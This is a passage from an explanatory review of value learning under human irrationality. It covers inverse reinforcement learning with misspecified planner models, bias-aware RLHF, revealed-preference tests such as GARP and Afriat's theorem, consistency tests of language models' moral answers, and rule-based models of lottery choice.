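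| What the learner does about the planner | Share of possible reward, averaged over 12 simulated people |
|---|---|
| Assumes it is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns it, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns it with no starting point | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. For the simulated person who plans perfectly, the learner with no starting point predicted 72 per cent of her moves on new grids with different walls, but it learned almost nothing about what she wanted. The learner that started from an optimal planner predicted 64 per cent.

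These results do not show that learning an agent's biases helps in practice. The network only approximates planning. When the simulated agent planned perfectly, Shah and colleagues recovered 98 per cent of the possible reward with an exact planner, against 86 to 89 per cent with the network. The exact planner assumes that every agent is optimal, yet it also recovered between 87 and 99 per cent from each of the biased agents without noise. Most of these agents still ended up at the best square, so the learner could tell where it was. When noise was added to the perfect agent, the exact planner recovered under 9 per cent. In these grids, then, much of the benefit of learning a planner came from coping with noise.

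Shah and colleagues call the assumption of a constant planner very strong, since people may have special heuristics for certain kinds of tasks. A network could in principle represent a switch between decision rules, but the learner cannot distinguish such a switch from a change in what the person wants unless it already has her rewards on both sides of the switch.

### What a known bias can reveal

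Mistakes can even help, if the learner knows what they are. To show this, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a perfect planner:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a)·(R(s,a,s′) + γ·V(s′)).

Each simulated bias comes from changing one part of the Bellman equation. Replacing the maximum with a softmax makes the agent's choices noisy. Changing the transition probabilities P produces optimism or an illusion of control, and changing the reward R produces an agent that minds losses more than it likes gains. Lowering the discount factor γ, or stopping the calculation after a few steps, makes the agent shortsighted.

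In a simulated driving task, a car had to merge into a lane, and the learner had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had. The functions differed in, for example, how much she cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever her reward function was, so the learner could infer almost nothing from her behaviour. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged.

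Chan and colleagues measured how much information the learner gained, in nats. Identifying the right one of four equally likely reward functions takes log 4, or about 1.39 nats. The learner gained 0.696 nats, about half of that, from the most shortsighted driver, which had a horizon of three steps. It gained 0.562 from the driver with a horizon of five and only 0.004 from the best driver, which had a horizon of seven.

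Noise can also help, because errors that follow the softmax (Boltzmann) formula show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Chan and colleagues prove that, for any number of possible reward functions, there are cases in which Boltzmann behaviour fully identifies the reward while perfect behaviour gives no information about it.

They also tried eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments. With 30 observed steps, every kind except the one that distorts gains and losses had some strength at which the learner inferred more than it did from perfect behaviour. But they picked the best strength for each kind afterwards, and many other strengths made inference worse. The result shows that a known bias can help inference, but it doesn't show that people's actual biases do.

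Inferring values this way also depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat irrational people as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. For instance, a shortsighted person goes to a small reward nearby because she cannot see the large one further off, and the learner concludes that she values the two almost equally. An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. A learner usually beat the Boltzmann model even if it knew the kind of bias but not its strength, or mistook one form of shortsightedness for another.

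The learner's knowledge of the planner separates preference from error here, and each simulated person has one planner throughout. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real people show a mix of irrationalities, some of which are still undiscovered.

### Which wrong models are safe

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. In their setup, a person turns her reward function R into a policy g(R), and a learner with unlimited data assumes that she uses a different planner, f. The learner settles on some R′ for which f(R′) = g(R), and it tolerates the error if R′ is always equivalent to R. They consider a weaker kind of equivalence, which requires R and R′ to have the same best policies, and a stronger kind, which requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

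| Model the learner assumes | Errors that keep the best policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any planner that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy (reward plus a bonus for variety) | A set with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

The Boltzmann model is thus fairly safe if the learner only needs to know what is best for a person who usually does what is best. The woman who chooses between flats in a circle is not such a person, because under any ranking of the three flats there is at least one menu from which she always takes the worse flat.

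None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong belief about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate found the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose the rate rather arbitrarily.

Suppose a woman can rent a flat worth 10 to her that is available now, or one worth 11 that becomes available in ten months. She discounts the future by 2 per cent a month, so the later flat is worth 11 × 0.98¹⁰ = 8.99 to her today. With β = 1, she takes the earlier flat 73 per cent of the time. A learner is given β and the value of the earlier flat, but its model of her uses a discount rate of 1 per cent a month. It correctly infers from her choices that the later flat is worth 8.99 to her today, then divides by 0.99¹⁰ to remove the effect of the wait and gets 9.94 instead of 11. An error of one percentage point in the discount rate has made the learner rank the later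 flat below the earlier one, so it would choose the wrong flat for her if both were available today.

She loses 1 out of 11 through this mistake, since the flats were close in value. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not distinguish this small loss from a large one, because it requires the best policy to be exactly right. They expect a nearly correct discount rate to lead to a nearly correct reward function, but leave the question to later work.

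Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had already studied how error in the inferred reward depends on error in the assumed model of the person. They found that in any problem with continuous actions, for every assumed model and every set of observations, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong.

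In their example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and her reward is a^θ·(1 − a)^(1−θ). If θ is near 0, she likes low numbers, and if θ is near 1, she likes high ones. The learner assumes that her chance of picking a number is proportional to exp(reward). This is true unless θ is below 0.001, in which case she is a billion times more likely than the formula implies to pick a number in one tiny interval.

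Suppose the interval is a trillionth wide and centred on 0.99, and the learner sees her pick 0.99. Under the learner's model, this pick is 2.7 times as likely if θ is near 1 as if θ is near 0, so it infers that she likes high numbers. Under the correct model, the pick is hundreds of millions of times as likely if θ is near 0, so she probably likes low numbers, the opposite of what the learner infers. Yet the learner's model is almost perfect, since a person with θ near 0 would pick from that interval only about 6 times in 10,000.

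Hong and colleagues describe such a person as adversarial, because her one oddity lies exactly where the learner happened to look. A learner that watched her for longer would see more low numbers than high ones and correct itself. They also prove a more hopeful result. Write θ for the true reward parameters, θ′ for the inferred ones, π for the person's policy and π′ for the policy that the learner's model predicts from the true parameters. Under certain conditions,

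E‖θ′ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c)·E[KL(π‖π′)],

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Better models of people then guarantee a smaller possible error in the inferred reward.

The main condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with c measuring how strongly it curves. Roughly, if a person already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a nine-square grid where a nearly optimal agent violates this condition. Because a concave function cannot jump, the guarantee also excludes some of the people who matter most here, those who change their decision rule abruptly once the difference in reward passes a threshold.

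Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on real behaviour. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a craft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached a pad that was off to one side, and the learner had to infer from their play where the pad was. The researchers changed the learner's model of the players in steps, from near-perfect play towards a copy of how the ten people played, and its estimates improved. This is encouraging but limited, since the learner had to find only one number and the "human" it studied was a single program trained on all ten players.

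### Models from 2025 and 2026

The work so far gives each person one fixed planner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who study people still discovering what they like, let the planner change with time. They separate preference from error by assuming that errors fade. If a person's choices settle into the softmax pattern, their guarantee holds even if she starts with badly wrong ideas of what each option is worth, as long as her total error grows more slowly than the number of choices she makes. If her total error grows like the square root of that number, the learner's average error shrinks roughly like one over the square root. The guarantee is weaker when she takes some options very rarely, because the learner has little evidence about them. It does not cover a viewer who never settles and keeps choosing films by one rule on weekdays and another at weekends.

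Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains chatbots on people's comparisons of answers, usually with one β for all comparisons, as if they were equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. They start from cases like the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true.

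A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice. The comparison then gets

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k·(t − D))),

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. A choice that looks unbiased gets a β near 1, and a choice that looks biased gets one near 0 and hardly counts.

This can work even when most of the data are biased. Suppose people choose the biased answer to a question three times and the correct answer once. With a single β, the fitted reward is higher for the biased answer, whatever β is. With separate values, it is higher for the correct answer if the β for choosing that answer is more than three times the β for choosing the biased one.

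Horter and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 questions designed to provoke 29 cognitive biases, with simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The language model chose the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time before training, less than 2 per cent after training with a fixed β, and 67.6 per cent after training with the adjusted β. When the simulated people preferred the biased answer five times out of six, the model trained with the adjusted β still chose the correct answer 53.5 per cent of the time.

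The judge does the separating, so the results depend heavily on how accurate it is. For the 21 biases the judge recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, the trained model's accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four where the judge's accuracy was close to chance, the gain was at most one percentage point. Horter and colleagues also helped the judge by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where it had the answers the wrong way round, and by choosing k and t according to how well they separated correct answers from biased ones.

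This method allows a person to switch rules, since she can reason carefully about one question and follow a misleading shortcut on the next. It does not infer which rule she used, as researchers have done with mixtures of rules in lottery choices. It also relies on questions that have a correct answer. It is harder to label a preference for the familiar brand as bias or loyalty. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people said they preferred, but reply that they do this only where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally.

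Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to model the shortcuts people use when choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney. Earlier interviews had found that some people consider whether a patient has any dependents but ignore how many. Others just count the features that favour each patient.

Cousins and colleagues' model, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, has two stages. First, an editing rule transforms each feature of each patient, for instance by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some". The learner infers these rules from one person's choices. Then a fixed rule, such as the Bradley-Terry formula, combines the edited features into a probability of choosing each patient. They report that such models predict people's choices at least as well as earlier models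 and also show how each feature affects the decision.

They derive the two stages from axioms about choice. One is that the order of the two options does not matter. Another is that the probability of choosing x over z depends only on the probabilities of choosing x over y and y over z. Together with a technical condition, these imply that each option has a score and that people choose the higher-scoring option more often. The model therefore does not fit the woman whose choices between flats form a cycle. How a person edits one feature of a patient may depend on that patient's other features, but not on the other patient. For example, a person could count dependents for young patients and ignore them for old ones. The model cannot represent a rule like the woman's, which changes when the *difference* between two rents passes 50.

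The axioms and the two stages thus separate how a person processes information from how she combines it, but they do not separate her values from her mistakes. A person who treats one dependent and four dependents the same may believe the number should not matter, or may be saving effort. The learned editing rule is the same in both cases.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, accept that the data may never single out one reward function. They keep every reward function that fits the data, whereas most algorithms pick one and treat it as true. They then choose the action whose worst result across that set is least bad, and call the size of that worst loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. If it is too large, the learner needs more data or must accept a weaker guarantee.

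Suppose the flat-hunter's helper has narrowed down what she values to two accounts. If she cares about quality, flats A, B and C are worth 0, 0.6 and 1 to her. If she cares about rent, they are worth 1, 0.6 and 0. Choosing A or C risks a loss of 1, while choosing B loses 0.4 on either account. B is therefore the robust choice, although it is not the best flat on either account. If the helper had to report a reward function instead of choosing a flat, the safest one, measured by ordinary distance, would be the average of the two, or 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. As Lazzati and Metelli point out, a reward function chosen this way need not fit the data.

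In this approach, the helper separates the woman's values from her decision rules by assuming something about how behaviour relates to reward. She could assume that the woman follows the softmax formula, which leaves no room for switching between rules. Or she could assume only that the woman's choices fall short of the best possible by at most some amount, which allows any mixture of rules. This weaker assumption is useless for the three flats. Whatever the flats are worth to the woman, the total loss from her three choices is exactly the difference in value between the best flat and the worst. If the helper assumes that this difference is 1 and allows a total loss of 1, every ranking of the flats remains possible, and any flat the helper picks could be the worst.

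## Shoppers on budget lines: testing for one stable preference

The economists' test for a stable preference works without a model of a person's mistakes, but it requires data on how she divides a budget between goods at known prices.

### Two purchases that conflict

On Monday apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a shopper spends 10 on 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and she spends 10 on 4 apples and 2 pears.

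On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket for 8, with 2 to spare, but she chose a different one. On Tuesday she turned down Monday's basket, which would also have cost 8. If a single ranking guided both choices, it would have to place each basket above the other, which is impossible.

On day t, the shopper faces prices p_t and buys basket x_t. At those prices, any basket x costs p_t·x. Basket x_t is *directly revealed preferred* to x_s if p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t, and strictly so if x_s would have cost less. With more purchases, preferences can conflict in a cycle, with the first basket preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. GARP rules out such conflicts by requiring that if a chain of directly revealed preferences leads from one basket to another, the second is not strictly and directly revealed preferred to the first.

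The test assumes that the shopper always wants a little more of something. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that any purchases would pass without this assumption, because someone who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything. Such a shopper has constant utility, the economists' version of the zero reward that Ng and Russell saw as a problem. The assumption also excludes the mirror-image shopper of the impossibility theorem, who dislikes food and reliably buys what she likes least. It is a normative assumption, though few people would dispute it for groceries.

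### The utility functions that fit

Anyone who maximises a utility function of this kind satisfies GARP, since otherwise some basket would have to be better than itself. In 1967 Sidney Afriat proved the less obvious converse. His theorem, in the form that Dziewulski and colleagues give, states that the following are equivalent:

1. Some preference, under which she always wants a little more of something, makes every purchase the best she could afford.
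2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t·(p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t) for every pair of days s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase the best she could afford.

In the third statement, u_t is the utility of the basket she bought on day t, and λ_t is what an extra unit of money was worth to her that day. The utility of basket s can exceed that of basket t by at most λ_t times the extra money basket s would have cost on day t. For the conflicting purchases, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

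Now suppose that she buys 4 apples and 3 pears on Monday, and 3 apples and 4 pears on Tuesday. Each basket costs 10 on the day she buys it and would have cost 11 on the other day, so she never turned down either one. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + λ₂, and they have many solutions. Each solution gives a utility function that explains both purchases:

U(x) = min over t of [u_t + λ_t·(p_t·x − p_t·x_t)].

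If both u values are 0 and both λ values are 1, she likes the two baskets equally. In some other solutions she prefers Monday's basket, and in others Tuesday's. Every solution ranks Monday's basket above 6 apples and 1 pear, which she could have bought for 8 on Monday. But the solutions differ on whether she prefers those 6 apples and 1 pear to Tuesday's basket. The theorem therefore gives a set of utility functions, and a helper can rely on whatever they all have in common.

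### How large is a conflict?

Data from real people almost always contain some violations, so economists want to know how bad they are. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index counts a purchase as evidence against another basket only if that basket would have cost at most a fraction e of what she spent. Lowering e removes comparisons, and the index is the highest e at which no cycles remain. (Strictly, it is the point below which there are none.)

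For the shopper with the conflicting baskets, the index is 0.8. At e = 0.8, her spending of 10 counts as 8, which is exactly what the other basket would have cost, so neither purchase strictly beats the other. At any higher e, each strictly beats the other. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a score means there is a utility function under which she prefers each basket she bought to anything more than 20 per cent cheaper. Judged by that function, she may be wasting up to a fifth of her money.

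The index measures how severe a conflict is, not how many conflicts there are or what caused them. Another measure is how much money a trader could make from the shopper's inconsistency. A trader who knew her habits could buy each basket for 8 on the day it was cheap and sell it to her for 10 on the other day, making 4 on her total spending of 20. A third measure is the smallest number of purchases that must be removed to make the rest consistent, which here is one of the two. Chen and colleagues found that four such measures ranked people in much the same order.

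Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that the index can also miss a violation, equalling 1 even though GARP fails. This happens if one basket in the cycle would have cost exactly what the person spent, because the slightest reduction in e then breaks the cycle. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range makes such exact ties practically impossible.

### Consistency or luck?

In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) had 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, make 50 choices each. In every round, participants divided tokens between two accounts by clicking on a sloping budget line. A computer then picked one account at random, and only its tokens counted. Putting everything in the cheaper account gave the most tokens if that account was picked and nothing otherwise, while putting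 equal amounts in both guaranteed the same payoff either way. At the end, the computer picked one round to pay out in dollars.

Most participants came close to satisfying GARP. Later papers put their average index at 0.954 or 0.937. These averages are hard to interpret without a benchmark, because the index of someone who chooses at random depends on the budgets. Choi and colleagues therefore simulated 25,000 people who picked random points on the same kind of budget lines. With 50 choices each, the random choosers averaged 0.60, and all of them violated GARP at least once. The table shows how quickly the test weakens with fewer choices.

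| Choices per random chooser | No violations | Index above 0.95 | Index above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.2% | 37.3% | 50.6% |
| 25 | 4.3% | 14.3% | 28.9% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.05% |

A test's *power* is the chance that it rejects someone who doesn't follow the theory. With ten choices, a fifth of random choosers look perfectly rational.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) ran a larger online experiment using the same task, with 25 choices for each of 1,182 Dutch adults. The index averaged 0.881, and richer, younger and better-educated people scored somewhat higher. Households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education and several other differences. The index therefore seems to reflect something about how well people make decisions. But nearly three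 in ten random choosers score above 0.90 with 25 choices, so one person's score of 0.90 is weak evidence that she has a stable preference.

Random choice is also only one way of being irrational. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, trace the benchmark to Gary Becker in 1962 and cite later researchers who drew the simulated choices from real people's choices. They instead ask how many choices it would take to detect anyone whose behaviour is more than a given distance from rational. If budgets are random and demand changes smoothly with prices, any demand function that fits enough of a person's choices must be close to their real one. A rational demand function can then fit those choices only if the person is nearly rational.

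This gives a guarantee without a model of irrationality, but using it requires knowing how sharply demand can respond to prices. Gauthier and colleagues describe their results as mainly theoretical for this reason. The smoothness condition also excludes people who abruptly switch decision rules when prices cross a threshold.

### The same shoppers in a supermarket

If consistency reflected a general ability to act on one's preferences, people who are consistent in an experiment should also be consistent in a shop. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had records of what each customer paid for meat and vegetables over 24 months, and invited the same customers to make 22 choices between two accounts.

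The average index was almost the same in both settings, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but a person's score in one had no detectable relation to her score in the other. How much the choices depended on prices also differed greatly between the settings. Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets and shuffled her spending shares among them up to 10,000 times. In the experiment, 77 per cent of people were more consistent than at least 95 per cent of their own shuffled data, compared with only 23 per cent in the supermarket.

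Part of the gap may come from measurement, because the researchers could not observe shoppers' budget lines in the supermarket and had to construct them from monthly averages for meat and vegetables. Measurement cannot explain the whole gap, since scores were only weakly related even within the supermarket, both across kinds of food and across years. In a second experiment with 302 other customers, scores on tasks about risk, sharing and food were more closely related, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.41.

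Chen and colleagues also used GARP to look for changes in preference between situations. They split each customer's purchases into two groups, such as spring and autumn, and computed the index for each group and for both together. If the purchases in each season are consistent but the combined purchases are not, no single preference explains both seasons. A larger dataset has more chances to violate GARP, so they compared the drop in the index when the two seasons were combined with the drop when random groups of the same purchases were combined.

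Combining spring and autumn purchases lowered the index by 0.012, compared with 0.009 for random splits. Combining purchases made at mealtimes with those made at other times lowered it by 0.035, compared with 0.030 for random splits. Discounted and full-price purchases also differed, but working days and days off did not differ detectably. These effects are tiny, and the test does not show whether customers wanted different food in spring or used a different way of choosing it. A value learner can still use the test to find where a single preference stops fitting, without first specifying what might have changed.

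### With enough goods, almost anything passes

Most budget experiments involve two goods, but people's values concern far more. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) shows that the test becomes less informative as the number of goods grows, because a larger share of all possible ways of spending the budgets satisfies GARP. In one example with two budgets, the share is 82 per cent for two goods and about 95 per cent for three.

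For a fixed number of purchases and K goods, they prove that

share passing ≥ 1 − C·exp(−c·K),

where C depends on the number of purchases and c is positive and depends on the prices. The theorem requires relative prices to stay within fixed limits and to keep varying across goods as K grows. The share that fails therefore shrinks exponentially.

The reason is that every cycle includes a day when prices, averaged across goods, were higher relative to the shopper's budget than on the day she bought the next basket in the cycle. She could have afforded that basket at the higher prices only if it leaned heavily towards goods that were relatively cheap that day. A basket of only a few goods can easily lean that way by chance. When someone spreads her money at random over many goods, the high and low prices tend to cancel out, much as a long series of coin tosses comes out close to half heads.

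Crawford and Tian simulated random purchases at prices that varied as much as those paid by 2,100 households in Denver. With ten purchases, more than 90 per cent of the random behaviour passed the test once there were nine goods. With 50 purchases and 20 goods, 95 per cent still passed. So a value learner that finds a person's choices among complicated outcomes perfectly consistent may have learned almost nothing.

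Further assumptions can make the test demanding again. One is *separability*: preferences within one group of goods, such as fruit, do not depend on what the shopper buys from other groups. With 24 goods and ten purchases, 99.96 per cent of random behaviour satisfies GARP, but only 0.5 per cent passes if we also assume that the goods form six groups of four whose utilities add up. But a shopper who fails may still have a stable preference that is not separable.

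### Passing without a preference

A shopper who always spends half her budget on apples and half on pears, because halving is easy, satisfies GARP whatever the prices. The utility function U = log(apples) + log(pears) explains all her purchases, since equal spending always maximises it. A learner that adopted this function would infer that she values doubling her apples exactly as much as doubling her pears, even though she only halved her budget and never consulted the function.

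More data of this kind cannot correct the mistake, because the rule and the function predict the same purchase from every budget. Berkeley participant number 303 spent nearly equal amounts on the two accounts in almost every round. Choi and colleagues observe that this behaviour is consistent with logarithmic utility, but it is equally consistent with halving. The Dutch study acknowledges in a footnote that people may appear consistent because they adopt simple rules to cope with a complex task, in which case the preference they reveal may not be their true one.

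Chen and colleagues found signs of such rules. About a quarter of the people in their second experiment chose options near the middle whenever the two prices were similar. Among people who did this when choosing between risky accounts, 45 per cent also did it when dividing money with a stranger, compared with 20 per cent of the others. A link between people's attitudes to risk and to sharing could explain this, but Chen and colleagues think it more likely that people applied the same rule to similar screens.

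A rule can pass the test and still be plainly bad for the person who follows it. Someone who puts every token in the left-hand account scores a perfect 1, as would someone who cared only about that account. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever the left one is more expensive, she gets fewer tokens for no benefit. In the Dutch study, 29 people almost always chose the same end of the line.

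To catch such behaviour, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice to the data, with the accounts and their prices swapped. Anyone who cares only about payoffs and their probabilities should treat the two versions alike. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. By making an assumption about what people could sensibly want, the researchers found errors that a test of consistency alone had missed.

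Switching between rules does not necessarily lead to failure either. Berkeley participant 307 put everything in the cheaper account when the prices were far apart and nearly equal amounts in both when they were close. Choi and colleagues describe this as switching between two behaviours that make sense separately but contradict each other under standard expected utility. Yet a suitable utility function produces exactly this switch. Let x and y be the tokens in the two accounts, and let

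U(x,y) = min(α·x + y, x + α·y), with α > 1.

The best choice under U is equal amounts in both accounts when neither price is more than α times the other, and everything in the cheaper account otherwise. α can be read as a measure of how much the participant dislikes ending up with the smaller payoff, which is how Choi and colleagues interpret functions of this kind. It could also be the price ratio at which participant 307 changed rules, and GARP cannot distinguish between these two interpretations.

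Choices made with the same two rules can fail the test if the person switches between them at other times. Suppose she has 60 to spend in each of two rounds. She plays safe in the first and seeks the highest average payoff in the second, perhaps because her mood has changed.

| Round | Price in account A | Price in account B | Tokens she buys | Cost of her other choice at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
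| First | 5 | 10 | 4 in A, 4 in B | 50 |
| Second | 6 | 8 | 10 in A, 0 in B | 56 |

In each round she could have afforded what she chose in the other round with money left over, so the two choices violate GARP and her efficiency index is about 0.93. She would have passed the test if she had kept to either rule. The result therefore depends more on when she switches rules than on whether she has one or two. Other measures find the smallest number of rules that would explain her choices, and random utility models let her preference vary from one choice to the next, but the efficiency index does neither.

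### Revealed preference as inverse reinforcement learning

Vikram Krishnamurthy, an engineer at Cornell University, uses Afriat's theorem as a method of inverse reinforcement learning. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) imagine using a drone to test whether an enemy radar is adapting its behaviour to maximise some utility function. The drone's manoeuvres correspond to prices, and the radar's settings, which are constrained by its limited resources, correspond to a shopper's basket. If the manoeuvres and settings satisfy Afriat's inequalities, the observer can construct utility functions that explain the radar's behaviour and use them to predict its next actions.

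A later monograph, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025), compares the approach with classical IRL. Both methods solve linear inequalities, but Afriat's method first checks whether the agent is maximising anything. It also works with quantities that vary continuously and lets the observer choose what to try next. N observations give about N² inequalities in 2N unknowns, which are easy to solve with a standard linear programme.

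Krishnamurthy argues that a single best estimate of the utility function is not useful here. Any increasing transformation of a utility function leads to the same choices, so Afriat's method, unlike a softmax learner, does not recover how strongly the agent prefers one thing to another.

The set of functions shows a value learner which of the shopper's preferences can be inferred from the choices and which remain uncertain. A helper who saw the consistent purchases of apples and pears could safely give the shopper Monday's basket instead of 6 apples and 1 pear. Before replacing Tuesday's basket with 6 apples and 1 pear, she should ask the shopper, or arrange a purchase at prices that would reveal which the shopper prefers. If the set is empty, the helper learns that her model of the shopper is wrong.

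All of this holds only if the shopper maximises utility. The helper can also infer a set of utility functions from the half-and-half shopper's choices, but what those functions have in common may have nothing to do with what she wants. Inferring a set instead of a single function helps when there is too little data, but not when the helper is wrong about how she chooses.

Noise makes an empty set harder to interpret. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that if the observer measures the radar's actions imperfectly, a violation could come from measurement error or from a radar that isn't maximising. They build a statistical test to tell the two apart and choose the drone's manoeuvres to make the test more reliable. They also assume the radar is not deliberately choosing worse actions to confuse the observer.

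### Moral questions with prices

Budget lines need not involve money. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied the test to 39 language models' answers to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and whether it is acceptable to use personal data without consent for a large benefit to society. Each answer was a number from 0 to 5, so a set of answers was a basket of five numbers.

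In each of 161 rounds, a model had to pick one of 100 sets of answers that all satisfied a linear constraint. Like a budget, the constraint could require the model to agree less with one statement in order to agree more with another, at a rate that changed from round to round. We can safely assume that shoppers prefer more groceries to fewer, but someone who thinks 4 is the right answer to a question does not want a 5. Seror therefore allowed negative prices, which let two answers rise together and move away from what the respondent thinks is right.

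The 100 options might not include the one that a consistent model would have chosen, so some violations were to be expected. A model passed at the 5 per cent level if its consistency index was higher than that of 95 per cent of simulated respondents who chose at random from the same options. Seven of the 39 models passed, two of them also at the 1 per cent level. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed at the 5 per cent level by chance. The seven included versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but also Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model.

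These models date mostly from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Seror also cautions that consistent answers may only imitate moral discourse. They could even come from something simpler, such as always picking the options nearest the middle of the scale. The estimated ideal answers of the models that passed mostly lay close to the middle, between 2.2 and 3.06. A model that followed this rule would have a perfectly stable "moral preference" for neutrality, just as the half-and-half shopper has a stable preference for equal spending.

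Andrews reviews tests on other tasks, which give mixed results. Y. Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budget choices about risk, time, sharing and food, each with two goods and a limited number of budgets. Its average index was above 0.997 in each, higher than people's. Wen (2025) found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made it violate GARP considerably more. Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, but fewer when models reasoned at greater length before answering. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported that larger models have increasingly coherent values, while Ajayi and colleagues (2026) stress-tested such claims and found that much incoherence remained.

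It is not always clear what counts as a budget for a language model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (March 2026) notes that researchers treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the basket, although the theory is about one agent that faces explicit prices. The survey also found no study that had applied GARP directly to models trained with several newer methods of learning from human preferences. The usual training method fits a Bradley-Terry reward, which imposes more structure than GARP, but a consistent reward does not guarantee that the trained model will choose consistently.

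Andrews proposes using the test in training too, by penalising a model in proportion to how far its index falls below 1. This would need no human labels, since a computer can generate the choices and check them. He stresses that the penalty would make a model coherent but not necessarily good, because the utility function behind its choices could be terrible.

A stable preference should also stay the same when the wording of a choice changes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes being coherent about economic content from being unaffected by economically irrelevant features. A model can look like a textbook rational agent by the first standard and still fail the second. Andrews suggests including several descriptions of the same choice in one test, so that a model scores lower if its preferences change with the description.

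## Lottery choices sorted by rule: how few rules are enough

GARP tests whether a single preference could explain a person's choices. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, instead asks how few decision rules could explain a person's choices between lotteries. Economists and psychologists have proposed many such rules. People may rely on a few simple mechanisms when they face risk, or the mechanisms may be a convenient way to describe choices that seems to work because researchers design experiments to bring out the behaviour their theories predict. Seror's method is meant to help decide between these possibilities.

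### Eight rules

Each menu has a left lottery and a right lottery. A rule recommends one of them, or neither if they tie. The table applies Seror's eight rules to two menus that Erev, Ert and colleagues (2017) used in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*. On the high-odds menu, the left lottery pays 3 for certain and the right one pays 4 with probability 0.8. On the low-odds menu, the left lottery pays 3 with probability 0.25 and the right one pays 4 with probability 0.2. A lottery that doesn't win pays nothing.

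| Rule | What a person who follows it does | High odds | Low odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | She takes the lottery whose lowest payoff is higher. | 3 | Tie |
| Best case | She takes the lottery whose highest payoff is higher. | 4 | 4 |
| Modal payoff | She takes the lottery whose most likely payoff is higher. | 4 | Tie |
| Salience | She finds the pair of outcomes that contrast most and takes the lottery that pays more there. | 3 | 4 |
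| Regret | She takes the lottery that could fall less far short of the other one. | 3 | 4 |
| Disappointment | She takes the lottery that could fall less far short of its own most likely payoff. | 3 | Tie |
| Left only | She looks only at the left lottery and takes it. | 3 | 3 |
| Right only | She looks only at the right lottery and takes it. | 4 | 4 |

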